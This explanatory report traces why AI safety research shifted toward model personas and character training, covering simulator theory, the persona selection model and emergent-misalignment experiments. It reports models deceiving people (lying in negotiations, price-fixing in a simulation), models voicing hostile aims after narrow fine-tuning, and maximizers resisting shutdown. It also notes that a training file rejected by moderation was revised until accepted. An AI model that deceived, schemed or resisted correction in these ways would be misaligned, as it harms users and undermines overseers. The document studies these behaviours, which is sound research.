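# Why AI safety research turned toward personas and character: changed beliefs, commercial incentives and other causes

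## What changed in AI safety research, and what it means to ask why

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because they act in ways their developers did not intend. Many of the field's early theorists reasoned about an abstract agent that has a goal and takes whatever action serves it best. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers increasingly treated large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as characters with traits. They asked whether a model was honest, servile or spiteful, how it became that way, and how further training might change it. During the same period, companies set out to give their models a character.

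Several things happened in those years that could have caused this change, and their effects are hard to separate. To weigh them, we need to know roughly what a persona is and how large the change was.

### How developers make a chat model

A language model first learns to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, developers give the model an enormous collection of books, news articles, computer code and forum conversations, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) until it predicts well how each document continues. Researchers call the result a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, that predicting text well takes considerable skill. To continue a worked multiplication, a model needs a method for multiplying. To continue a story in which a woman asks an ex-colleague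 for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them believes and wants.

A base model continues documents rather than answering questions. Developers turn it into a chatbot by giving it a document that looks like a transcript, with a user's message followed by the start of a reply from someone labeled the Assistant. The text the model adds to the transcript serves as the answer. In 2021 Anthropic researchers built a rudimentary assistant this way by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question.

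Developers now also run the model on many such dialogues in post-training and adjust its parameters to make the replies they prefer more likely. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Outsiders can also fine-tune a model if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters.

Character training applies the ordinary algorithms of post-training to a new target, the model's traits. Lambert's 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks it above two weaker ways of changing how a model behaves. A user can ask the model to play a part, such as a burnt-out employee, which works surprisingly well but is not stable. A researcher can also steer the model by altering its internal activity while it runs, which leaves its parameters unchanged. Character training changes the parameters, so the traits persist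 in every conversation.

### Personas and maximizers

A persona is a cluster of traits, values and manners that a language model enacts as a single character. A base model can enact many personas because the text it learned to predict contains many people, real and fictional. The Assistant is the default character that post-training teaches a chat model to enact. Marks and colleagues argue that a model learns to enact many characters in pre-training, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them. They compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. On this comparison, we can discuss what the Assistant wants without deciding whether the language model wants anything similar.

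Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, describes a Claude model that promised company staff it would deliver their snacks in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why any developer would reward that reply. The reply is easier to explain if the model was playing a character drawn from a mostly human set.

The idea also has consequences for training. A developer who wants a model to keep its operating instructions confidential could reward it for claiming not to know them, or for saying that it cannot disclose them. Both replies keep the instructions secret, but the first is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding it would push the Assistant toward being the sort of character who lies about other things too. They generally advise developers to consider what sort of character would give a reply before rewarding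 it.

In the maximizer framing, an advanced AI is an agent that takes the action with the highest expected score, where outcomes are scored by how well they meet a fixed goal. Such an agent can't pursue its goal once it has been switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown. This argument doesn't depend on whether the agent is kind or resentful. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), part of the annual research survey Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists these instrumental reasons to resist shutdown or modification among the field's core difficulties.

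One small experiment can be read in two very different ways. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and they wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, using a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the phrase with making paperclips. The paperclip maker is the stock example of a dangerous maximizer, so someone who thinks of AI as a maximizer might take the answer as a hint of a real hidden aim. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded such an aim. They think the model gave the Assistant the sort of secret that AIs have in stories because the Assistant is an AI. That explanation leads to a different remedy, putting better stories about AI into the training data.

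This contrast is imperfect because a character can have goals too. Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. They grant that AI assistants sometimes do all of this. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximize profits in a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. They leave open whether this agency belongs only to the Assistant. The underlying model might have goals of its own and use the Assistant as a mask, or it might run the character as an operating system runs a program, without having any goals itself. A researcher can therefore study personas and still worry about maximizers. Work counts as persona-framed in this report if it states its question, method or explanation in terms of a model's persona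 or character, whatever the researchers believe about the underlying model.

### A short chronology

Most of these dates come from Lambert and from the earlier work that Marks and colleagues credit.

- 2022: Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus describe language models as simulating agents or characters.
- December 2022: Anthropic introduces Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers against a written list of principles.
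- 2023: Microsoft's Bing Chat, also known as Sydney, makes headlines by threatening and quarreling with its users.
- 2024: Anthropic describes the character training of Claude 3, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a statement of how its models should behave.
- Early 2025: Betley and colleagues report emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad behavior makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.
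- April 2025: OpenAI rolls back an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users to an absurd degree.
- Mid-2025: Teams at OpenAI and Anthropic find patterns of internal activity that correspond to personas and traits, and use them to steer models.
- August 2025: OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restores it for paying users within about a day after protests.
- November 2025: Maiya and colleagues publish the first open replication of the companies' character training.
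- December 2025: Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, explain why their nonprofit, the Center on Long-Term Risk, now studies personas.
- January 2026: Anthropic publishes a new constitution for Claude, a long prose account of the character it hopes to produce.
- February 2026: The persona selection model appears.
- November 2026: Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro, finds that safety papers have overtaken ethics papers at ten leading AI conferences.

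The list shows that the idea came well before most of the work. It cannot show how much work there was.

### Measuring the shift

The best counts available measure safety research as a whole. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* collected all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts, and put 2,328 in the AI safety class.

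| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers out of all accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

Silva finds a similar rise across 69,290 papers at ten conferences, with safety growing from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The agreement makes both counts more credible, but they could share errors because both include the same three large conferences and use a language model to read abstracts. There is still no serious doubt that the field grew very fast.

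The tracker doesn't show whether safety research turned toward personas. It sorts safety papers into 17 subdomains, such as interpretability (657 papers) and alignment training (457), and none is for personas or character. A paper that locates a trait inside a model would probably fall under interpretability, and one that trains a trait into a model under alignment training. The tracker's data and classification prompts are public, so someone could repeat the classification with a persona category.

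Even then the count would miss much of the relevant work. The tracker leaves out preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, which its makers call a large part of safety work, and they warn against reading it as a study of the whole safety field. The omission matters especially for personas, because janus's 2022 essay and *The Persona Selection Model* are both online posts. Some relevant work never becomes public. Lambert describes character training as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026, because most of it happens inside the leading companies.

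Searching for the word "persona" does not solve this problem, because it also finds a separate literature on synthetic personas, in which researchers give a model an invented human identity. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a literature review, used that search term to find such experiments. One of the persona descriptions reads, in full, "I am a woman. I have 2 kids." These experiments have little bearing on the character of the Assistant, but a keyword count would include them.

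The annual survey of research agendas, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, is a cruder measure than the conference counts but a better one for this purpose. It covers blog posts as well as papers, so it includes much of what the counts leave out. Its 2025 edition has an entry, *Character training and persona steering*, for work that aims to map, shape and control the personas of language models so that new models have traits like honesty and empathy and lack traits like sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth. The entry lists 13 outputs, including research papers from OpenAI and Anthropic and essays by independent writers. According to the survey's *Methodology*, "character training" was one of several sections new that year.

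But the reviewers redraw their categories every year, and they say they searched harder in 2025. That edition has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. A new category can also include old subjects. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) listed research on sycophancy under the indirect monitoring of deception, while the 2025 edition listed sycophancy as a trait that character training should remove. The 13 links are also under 2% of the 2025 total, which is little evidence that personas had taken over the field by the end of that year, although related work on written specifications for models has a separate section.

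### Four things that may have shifted

"The shift" could mean a change in the number of papers framed around personas, in their share of safety research, in vocabulary, or in what particular teams decided to work on. The evidence is better for some of these than for others.

The number of AI safety research outputs on personas and character has almost certainly risen, though nobody can reliably say by how much. Most of the 13 outputs in the 2025 survey appeared within a single year, and the chronology has many more entries per year after 2024 than before.

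We can say very little about whether persona-framed papers became a larger share of safety research. Safety papers at the three conferences multiplied by more than fifteen between 2022 and 2025, so persona-framed papers would have had to grow even faster to increase their share. Counting papers on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they choose, does not help much either. Of all the subdomains, it has the closest ties to the maximizer framing, but the conference tracker lists only 27 of its 2,328 safety papers there, or three to four a year on average. That total combines all the years, so it cannot show whether the subject declined, and with so few papers a decline would be hard to detect at these conferences anyway.

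Growth this fast also changes who the researchers are. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* had a link to a known safety organization or funder; in 2026, 150 of 954 did. A field's average outlook can change because newcomers think differently, even if no established researcher changes their mind.

The vocabulary of AI safety research has clearly changed, which makes the other changes harder to see. *The importance of AI character*, from Forethought, another nonprofit that has taken up the subject, uses "character" so broadly that an AI rigidly following a fixed set of rules would have a character. By that definition, much of the older safety research was already about character. Some of the apparent growth must be relabeling, and no existing count separates relabeled work from new work.

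The decisions of particular teams are the best documented of the four, though each involves only a handful of people. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* is a clear case because it describes both what the team changed and why. The organization works to prevent AI from causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Its earlier experimental agenda focused on measuring properties of AI systems that might make such suffering more likely, especially through conflict. The team writes that it has since shifted to understanding and steering how those properties emerge, and that it chose to focus on personas because they allow it to study how malicious tendencies such as spite and sadism arise.

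### What would count as a cause

Why the shift happened is a counterfactual question. A factor caused a piece of work if, without that factor, the work would not have happened when and where it did. Had Bing Chat never threatened anyone, the Center on Long-Term Risk might still have turned to personas two years later, or another group might have done so instead. Whether Bing Chat counts as a cause therefore depends on whether one wants to explain this team's decision in 2025 or the existence of persona research at all.

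The test is well known to fail when two factors were each enough to produce the work. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so the test wrongly rules out both as causes. The remedy is to imagine the factors absent together as well as separately, but this is difficult for a research field that developed only once.

Four explanations compete:

- Researchers changed their minds about what kind of thing an advanced AI is, and came to find the maximizer a poor description of the systems in front of them.
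- Capable models became available for outsiders to retrain and inspect, and a chance finding then showed that personas were something one could run experiments on.
- Companies needed assistants that people would like and keep using, so they paid for work on character, and safety research followed the money and the products.
- Chatbots harmed or alarmed people in public, and the lawsuits and laws that followed made a model's manner toward its users a safety problem.

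These explanations can all be true of different parts of the shift. Commercial demand might explain the teams inside companies, while a chance finding explains the university papers. Several causes can also contribute to a single decision. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it works on personas because they are a useful abstraction for predicting how models behave in new situations, which is a belief about what AI systems are like. But the puzzles it hopes to explain include an incident, Bing Chat's threats, and an experimental finding, that some models turn malicious after narrow fine-tuning.

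## The view that researchers changed their minds about what kind of agent AI is

On this view, researchers turned to personas because they stopped believing that existing AI systems were maximizers. The older belief was reasonable, because in the 2010s reinforcement learning seemed the most likely route to general AI. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well, which tends to produce agents that pursue a goal. Then OpenAI's GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, wrote and conversed far better than any reinforcement learner had. AI safety theory was about goals and utility functions, but GPT-3 had no obvious goal. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus reports noticing a "dissonance between theory and practice" after GPT-3, both in the field's discussions and in janus's own thinking.

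Testimony like this supports the belief explanation because it comes from someone who knew the old framework, found that a system did not fit it, and looked for another.

### How a text predictor comes to simulate characters

Working out who wrote a document often helps to predict its text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a text that begins by promising the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so a model has few examples to copy and must estimate what else a person who believed it would believe.

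Andreas describes the writing of a text in three steps. An author with beliefs B and desires D is drawn from a population, forms a communicative intention I with probability p(I | B, D), and produces an utterance U with probability p(U | I). The training data contain only U. But B, D and I all affect what the author writes next, so a model that can estimate them from the opening of a text will predict the rest better.

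Andreas tested this on a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, including the contradictions. Each article was a list of ten statements its author believed, with no label for the author's type. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles and had it write new ones. Of these, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state partway through an article identified the author's type 98% of the time. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it wrote that type's statements 89% of the time.

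The network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, since its articles contradict one another. But Andreas could make it write like a particular author, and he thinks language models are agents only in the sense that they can imitate an agent.

janus drew a larger conclusion from the same idea. In janus's vocabulary, the trained predictor is a simulator, and the characters and things in the text it generates are simulacra. The laws of physics govern a person and a rock alike, but only the person wants anything. In the same way, a model can write a villain and the detective who catches him, and drop them both when the scene ends. Alignment theorists had generally assumed, without saying so, that the thing training produces is also the agent that acts. For GPT-3 these came apart.

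janus's case against calling the simulator itself a maximizer depends on how pre-training works. An agent that valued good predictions would have reasons to make the world's text more predictable, to improve itself, and to prevent anyone from shutting it down. But during pre-training the model never acts. It assigns probabilities to the next word of a text that already exists, and its output has no effect on what it reads next. Training therefore gives it no incentive to care about the consequences of its output, and janus had seen no evidence that it did.

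The scoring rule also differs from a maximizer's. The penalty for each word in the text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. If a text continues with "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time, the model minimizes its average penalty by giving each a probability of one half. A maximizer has no comparable reason to become more random under uncertainty.

A simulator may still be unsafe. janus also argues that a predictor can simulate agents that pursue any goal as skillfully as the predictor's own abilities allow, and these could include a dangerous maximizer.

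Eight months later, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) brought janus's idea into an academic paper, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They illustrate it with a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot thinks of an object and the user tries to guess it. If the user gives up, the chatbot names the object, but regenerating that answer sometimes produces a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The chatbot therefore can't have settled on one at the start. They think of characters in the same way, with the model keeping many possible characters open and the conversation narrowing them down. They conclude that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own and that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down".

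They restrict their discussion to base models, before any reinforcement learning. They also grant that once a chatbot can send email, the difference between acting for itself and role-playing an agent that does starts to look moot.

By June 2025 the idea had become a criticism of how companies train their models. In *the void*, a 17,000-word essay, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers specified very little about the Assistant when they invented it, so models had to fill in the rest, partly from whatever people had written about chatbots. In a comment under the essay, nostalgebraist rejects Anthropic's distinction between training a model's character and training it to be helpful and harmless, writing that "character training is alignment training, always!" On this view, developers who reward some replies over others are creating a character whether they mean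 to or not, and the character will be worse if they don't realize they are doing it.

Andreas had described language models, and nostalgebraist went further by saying what safety researchers should work on. People in a position to act on that advice read the essay. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that he agreed with nearly all of it, except the claim that gloomy writing about AI could make models worse. He thought such writing might slightly shift the odds between a good and a bad persona, but that post-training would then swamp the effect.

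### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues published the persona selection model in February 2026. They do not claim the idea is original, but they put it in a form that yields predictions and collected the evidence for it.

If developers train a model to answer message x with reply y, the Assistant should become more like the sort of character who would give that reply. The strictest version treats training as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

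P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c)

Here c is a possible character for the Assistant, P(c) is the weight the model gave that character before training, and P(y | x, c) is the probability that such a character would answer x with y. Suppose an honest Assistant starts out 99 times as likely as a dishonest one, but the dishonest one is ten times as likely to give the rewarded reply. A single training example then changes the odds from 99:1 to 99:10. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence, but only the direction of the effect matters for their argument.

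The persona view explains some results that otherwise look arbitrary. Researchers who trained a model to use archaic names for birds found that it also said the United States has 38 states. On this view, that happens because a person who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century. Emergent misalignment has a similar explanation, and so does a remedy for it called inoculation prompting, in which researchers keep the bad replies in the training data but rewrite the user's messages so that the user asks for those replies. A model trained to write insecure code on request does not turn malicious, because doing what a user asks is not a sign of malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to be a bully if we praise him for bullying, but learns to act if we praise him for playing a bully in the school play.

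The behavioral evidence is weaker. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. These replies suggest that the models draw on human characters, but a program that merely copied common phrases could also produce many of them.

Studies of models' internal activity give stronger evidence that post-training builds the Assistant from characters the model already represents. Researchers studying GPT-4o found a pattern of activity that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Another group found a direction in models' internal activity that encodes being an AI assistant and also exists in the base models, where it seems to represent humans with an assistant's manner. Both findings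 would be less expected if post-training had built the Assistant from scratch. Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may be better at finding representations that post-training reused than ones it created, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

Some replies don't sound like any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and then that it was true. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to play a knowledgeable Assistant and failing, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. They may be right, but it is hard to say what would refute the theory if human-like behavior counts as good acting and strange behavior as bad acting. Most of the results they discuss also came out before their essay, so they are a weaker test of the theory than advance predictions would be.

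### Is there any agency outside the Assistant?

Whether the maximizer framing still applies depends on whether the Assistant is a mask worn by a model with its own goals or the model only runs the character, a question Marks and colleagues leave open. Intermediate cases are also possible. Suppose developers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The Assistant might become a liar, or the model might learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole would deceive its users even though neither character would lie. A researcher who studied only the characters' honesty could miss this deception.

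Marks and colleagues report an experiment that is hard to interpret for the same reason. They wrote a user message saying that a coin flip would decide Claude's task, with heads meaning a harmless probability puzzle and tails meaning a script for poisoning a city's water supply. They cut the message off just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected the result even though the model was writing as the user. This could mean that the underlying model has acquired preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes.

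Marks and colleagues expect personas to explain most behavior mainly because a model that has already learned to simulate people with goals can become an assistant by adapting that ability, and training tends to reuse what a model has already learned. But reinforcement learning has produced superhuman players of chess and Go from networks that had never seen a human game, so agency doesn't require a persona. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give other kinds of agency more opportunity to develop. Their impression was that the persona view had not become a worse guide during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year. Researchers who hold this view have changed their minds about today's assistants but haven't ruled out that later systems could be maximizers.

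### From a belief to a research agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk's argument shows how such a belief can lead researchers to choose particular projects. It starts from the premise that developers can train a model in only some situations but need it to behave well in all the others. Developers would therefore like to know which facts about a model predict its behavior in situations nobody has tried.

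The team proposes personas, which it defines loosely as collections of correlated propensities. If spite and deceit tend to go together in a model, then training that affects one will probably affect the other, including in situations outside the training data. Shaping a model's character this way could help most where developers can't reward the right behavior directly. For example, to train a model never to cheat, they would need tasks on which cheating is impossible, and those are hard to design. A scheming model might also score as well as an honest one, in which case developers couldn't tell them apart by their scores.

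Another reason is the team's mission to prevent extreme suffering. If an AI has the wrong values, the team would much rather it be indifferent to people than sadistic.

It then explains how the whole program could fail. If an AI were a perfectly rational utility maximizer, its utility function, its beliefs and its decision theory (its rule for choosing between actions) would fully determine what it did, leaving nothing for character to explain. Such an AI would act spitefully exactly when spite served its goal, and character training could not change that without changing the goal. The program could also fail if strong enough training always produced certain tendencies because they are useful for almost any goal. A footnote adds that personas might survive even then, as bundles of habits that had worked well, because no real AI could calculate every consequence of every action and so it would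 have to rely on habits.

By this reasoning, someone confident that advanced AI will be a near-perfect maximizer should not work on personas. The agenda therefore required the belief that it might not be one. That belief was not sufficient, however, because the team gives another reason for the agenda.

It calls the agenda "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's, and adds that the team doesn't know what else it could study empirically now that would be much more likely to carry over to those systems. That second reason is about what researchers can study, and it would appeal even to someone who thought personas only moderately likely to matter. A public case for an agenda also includes the reasons most likely to persuade readers, which may not be the reasons the team chose it.

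### What the view predicts

If changed beliefs drove the shift, groups with nothing to sell should also have turned to personas, and researchers who changed their minds should have dropped projects that assumed AI would be a maximizer. Evidence against the persona view should also slow work on personas.

Groups without products also turned to personas. The Center on Long-Term Risk is a nonprofit, Andreas wrote his paper at MIT, and two of the three people who wrote the role-play paper were at EleutherAI, a research collective. So selling a chatbot wasn't necessary to take up the idea, although these examples don't show whether such groups moved as early or as far as the companies did.

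There is less sign of anyone abandoning maximizer-based projects. The Center changed direction, but its earlier experiments measured properties of AI systems that might lead to conflict, which doesn't require a belief in maximizers. janus had changed their view of which systems were likely to arrive, but still used older concepts such as goal-directedness and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) and still found the theoretical argument that agents are dangerous compelling. Someone who changes their mind like this may add questions about characters to their work without giving up the old ones. Many persona researchers are also new to the field and had no earlier project to drop, so this prediction is a poor test of the explanation.

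### The gap between 2022 and 2025

Timing is a bigger problem for this view. janus published in September 2022 and Andreas that December. On January 26, 2023, Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, explained to the many readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, why language models did not fit the old categories of agents, genies and oracles. Shanahan and colleagues followed in May. Anyone in AI safety who was going to be persuaded by the argument alone had ample chance to hear it by mid-2023, yet most of the persona research in the 2025 survey of the field appeared about two years later.

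Defenders of the belief explanation can reply that most researchers won't change their work because of an argument alone, and that they were waiting for experiments. The timing of the evidence supports this reply. In 2022 Andreas had his toy encyclopedia and a few studies of real models. One of his clearest examples was a 2017 study in which researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, which is far simpler than representing a character. Much of the evidence that Marks and colleagues cite, including emergent misalignment, inoculation prompting and the internal representations of personas, dates from 2025.

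Marks's published views also moved in the direction this reply would suggest. In mid-2025 he told nostalgebraist that surrounding models with a more hopeful story about AI might help a bit, but not much, because post-training would matter more. In February 2026 he and his co-authors recommended adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data, citing a new experiment in which more descriptions of good AI behavior in the pre-training data led to a better-behaved assistant. This example is only suggestive, because Marks's earlier doubts were about a broader proposal and he does not say that the experiment changed his mind.

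The reply also weakens the changed-belief explanation. If researchers would not act until they had seen experiments, then whatever made the experiments possible helped cause the shift, and changed belief would be a step through which that cause worked.

Marks and colleagues write that they had found the persona view useful for "the past few years", which suggests that at least some people at Anthropic held it before most of the 2025 results existed. Those people did not get the belief from the experiments, but the experiments may have given them a way to act on it. That would explain the delay without any change of mind in 2025.

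### The objection from reinforcement learning

janus's argument relied on the fact that a model in pre-training never sees the results of its actions. Developers have since trained models heavily with reinforcement learning on long tasks, where the model acts and the outcome determines how its parameters change. A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay argues that this feedback pushes models toward having some agency and a concept of themselves, and that the simulator picture now gets in the way of clear thinking. David Krueger made a related point in reply to nostalgebraist. If some personas act in ways that influence their own training, they will gain ground over the others, and the model will look less and less like a neutral simulator.

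A later defense of janus, *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, concedes that reinforcement learning deserves attention in its own right. But a chatbot still gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and reinforcement learning needs an assistant character to start from. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist reports that the personas of newer assistants feel less coherent even as the models become more capable. These are one person's impressions, but nostalgebraist had done a great deal to promote the persona view.

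The objection does not seem to have moved anyone's research away from personas. The commenter calls the Center's agenda obviously useful and works on it too. The commenter's alternative, a model with one central character that can still play others, much as a person can, is also a theory of personas. The Center's *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* turns the objection into research questions. It asks how far reinforcement learning wears away the personas a model started with, and whether such training always ends in "utility-maxxing". It also proposes a way to protect a persona during the training. A comment below the list suggests taking a model that has learned to cheat on programming tasks, training its character using only examples in Python, or examples with no programming at all, and testing whether it still cheats in another programming language.

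We would expect researchers to test a serious objection whether they chose personas because of what they believe about AI or because the experiments were easy to run. The two groups would behave differently only if the results came out badly, for example if long reinforcement learning reliably erased a model's character and left something close to a maximizer. The Center has written that it may change its view as reinforcement learning becomes more important. If it got such a result and carried on as before, belief would be a poor explanation of why it studies personas.

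## The view that usable models and a chance finding opened the field

Researchers tend to study what they can run experiments on. On this view, the theory that language models simulate characters had little effect on research after 2022 because few people could test it on a capable model. The subject became a research field after companies let outsiders retrain such models and one team, while looking for something else, found a result that seemed to be about character.

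### Access and cost in 2024

Researchers need to be able to train a model to find out how training changes its character. OpenAI keeps the parameters of its GPT-4 models private, but it has sold fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads a file of sample conversations, and OpenAI trains a private copy of the model on them. The customer can then talk to that copy but cannot see its internal activity.

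At first, customers could fine-tune GPT-4 and GPT-4o only through an experimental program. On August 20, 2024, OpenAI let every paying developer fine-tune GPT-4o for $25 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), according to its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). One pass through a two-million-token file therefore cost $50. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuning GPT-4o cost about a third as much as fine-tuning GPT-4.

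Owain Evans leads research at Truthful AI, the small Berkeley nonprofit behind the chance finding. One of his earlier papers tested whether models can introspect. His team trained one model to predict its own answers to odd questions and a second model to predict the first one's answers, to see whether the first had an advantage. In a 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Evans estimated that the experiments had cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps $50,000, and recalled that GPT-4 had been expensive to fine-tune. Few graduate students can afford that, though a nonprofit with a grant can.

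Evans gave two motives for the introspection work. The first was safety, because an honest model might report that it had picked up a goal its developers never intended. The second was the moral status of AI systems. We learn whether people are suffering partly by asking them, and he wanted to know whether a model's answer could be evidence of anything beyond its training data. Both motives led his team to ask models about themselves, though neither came from the theory of personas.

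### How the team found emergent misalignment

In a related project, the team fine-tuned models on a particular behavior without naming it, then asked them to describe themselves. A model trained to always take the riskier of two options described itself as bold. It also tended to describe Alice, a person it had no information about, as bold, unless the training data included other characters with different habits. So the team was already treating the Assistant as one character among several before it made its best-known discovery.

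The team submitted this work to a conference by the October 1, 2024 deadline, and then kept experimenting when it could have published. Its backlog of failed experiments included a test of whether a model trained to write insecure code would know that it did so. The test had failed because OpenAI's moderation system rejected the training file. Jan Betley tried again, and OpenAI accepted a revised file.

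Betley then asked the new model how well aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself much lower than the original model did. His colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested checking whether the rating was accurate. The model refused to give them a recipe for napalm, but when they asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it eventually produced a clearly misaligned answer.

Betley thinks the team was very lucky. It could have published without the extra experiments, or given up when OpenAI rejected the file. He would probably have missed the effect with a smaller file, because it is very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000. Even with the full file, the final wording of the "three thoughts" question gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, and the team had sampled far fewer than a hundred answers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 talk at the ICML conference,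 Betley, Tan and colleagues called the finding "a coincidental discovery".

But the researchers were well placed to make this chance finding. Betley says he doesn't know why he asked the model about its alignment, since the experiment was about code. Evans remembers the question as another test of whether the model could describe itself accurately. If Evans is right, their research program made the question fairly likely, and the chance part was that the model's answer turned out to be true.

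Evans also told Filan that the effect was not that hard to discover and that someone could perhaps have shown it in the original GPT-4. If so, another group would probably have found it within a few years, and luck better explains when the effect was found, and by whom, than why the field exists.

The discovery depended more on access to usable models than on luck. Betley preferred OpenAI's service to open-weight models because the effect was much stronger in GPT-4o than in the best open model the team tried, and because the service made experiments easy to revise and rerun. A team that could afford only open models in 2024 might have asked the same questions and missed the effect.

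### What the experiment found

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. It appeared in *Nature* eleven months after the first preprint. The training file paired 6,000 requests for coding help with replies containing code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning. After training on this file, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

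The team then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and coherence, and the team discarded the incoherent ones. On eight selected questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The misaligned answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion to invite leading Nazis to dinner. The rate depended on the choice of questions, and was 6% on a broader set that the team had fixed in advance.

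The team trained three kinds of comparison model to find out what caused this:

- **Secure code.** Models that saw similar requests with safe replies did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough.
- **Harmful requests.** Models trained to stop refusing such requests complied with them but showed little malice elsewhere. The insecure-code model mostly went on refusing. Researchers call the removal of refusals jailbreaking, and this result showed that emergent misalignment was something else.
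- **Insecure code on request.** These models saw the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. They did not become misaligned either.

The last comparison most strongly suggested an explanation based on character, because the code was the same and only what it implied about the writer had changed. Evans explained the result as a change in the Assistant's character, an explanation similar to the later persona selection model.

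In their talk, Betley and colleagues also reported that a model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the transcript labeled it as the assistant, but under 6% of the time when the label was "User_2". This fits the idea that training had changed one particular character. But the team found more misalignment when a question's format resembled the training data, so the new label may have lowered the rate by changing the format.

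Emergent misalignment also depends on how capable the model is. Betley and colleagues found it nearly absent in weaker models and present in about half of GPT-4.1's answers. This helps explain why persona research grew rapidly only long after janus and Andreas published in 2022. The same experiment on GPT-3.5 would have shown much less emergent misalignment, and the stronger GPT-4o became generally available for fine-tuning only about three months before the discovery.

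### From a strange result to persona features

Four months after the preprint, OpenAI researchers published a follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They first checked that the effect was not limited to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Training on either kind of wrong answer made models broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment. When a user needed money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice told them to rob a bank.

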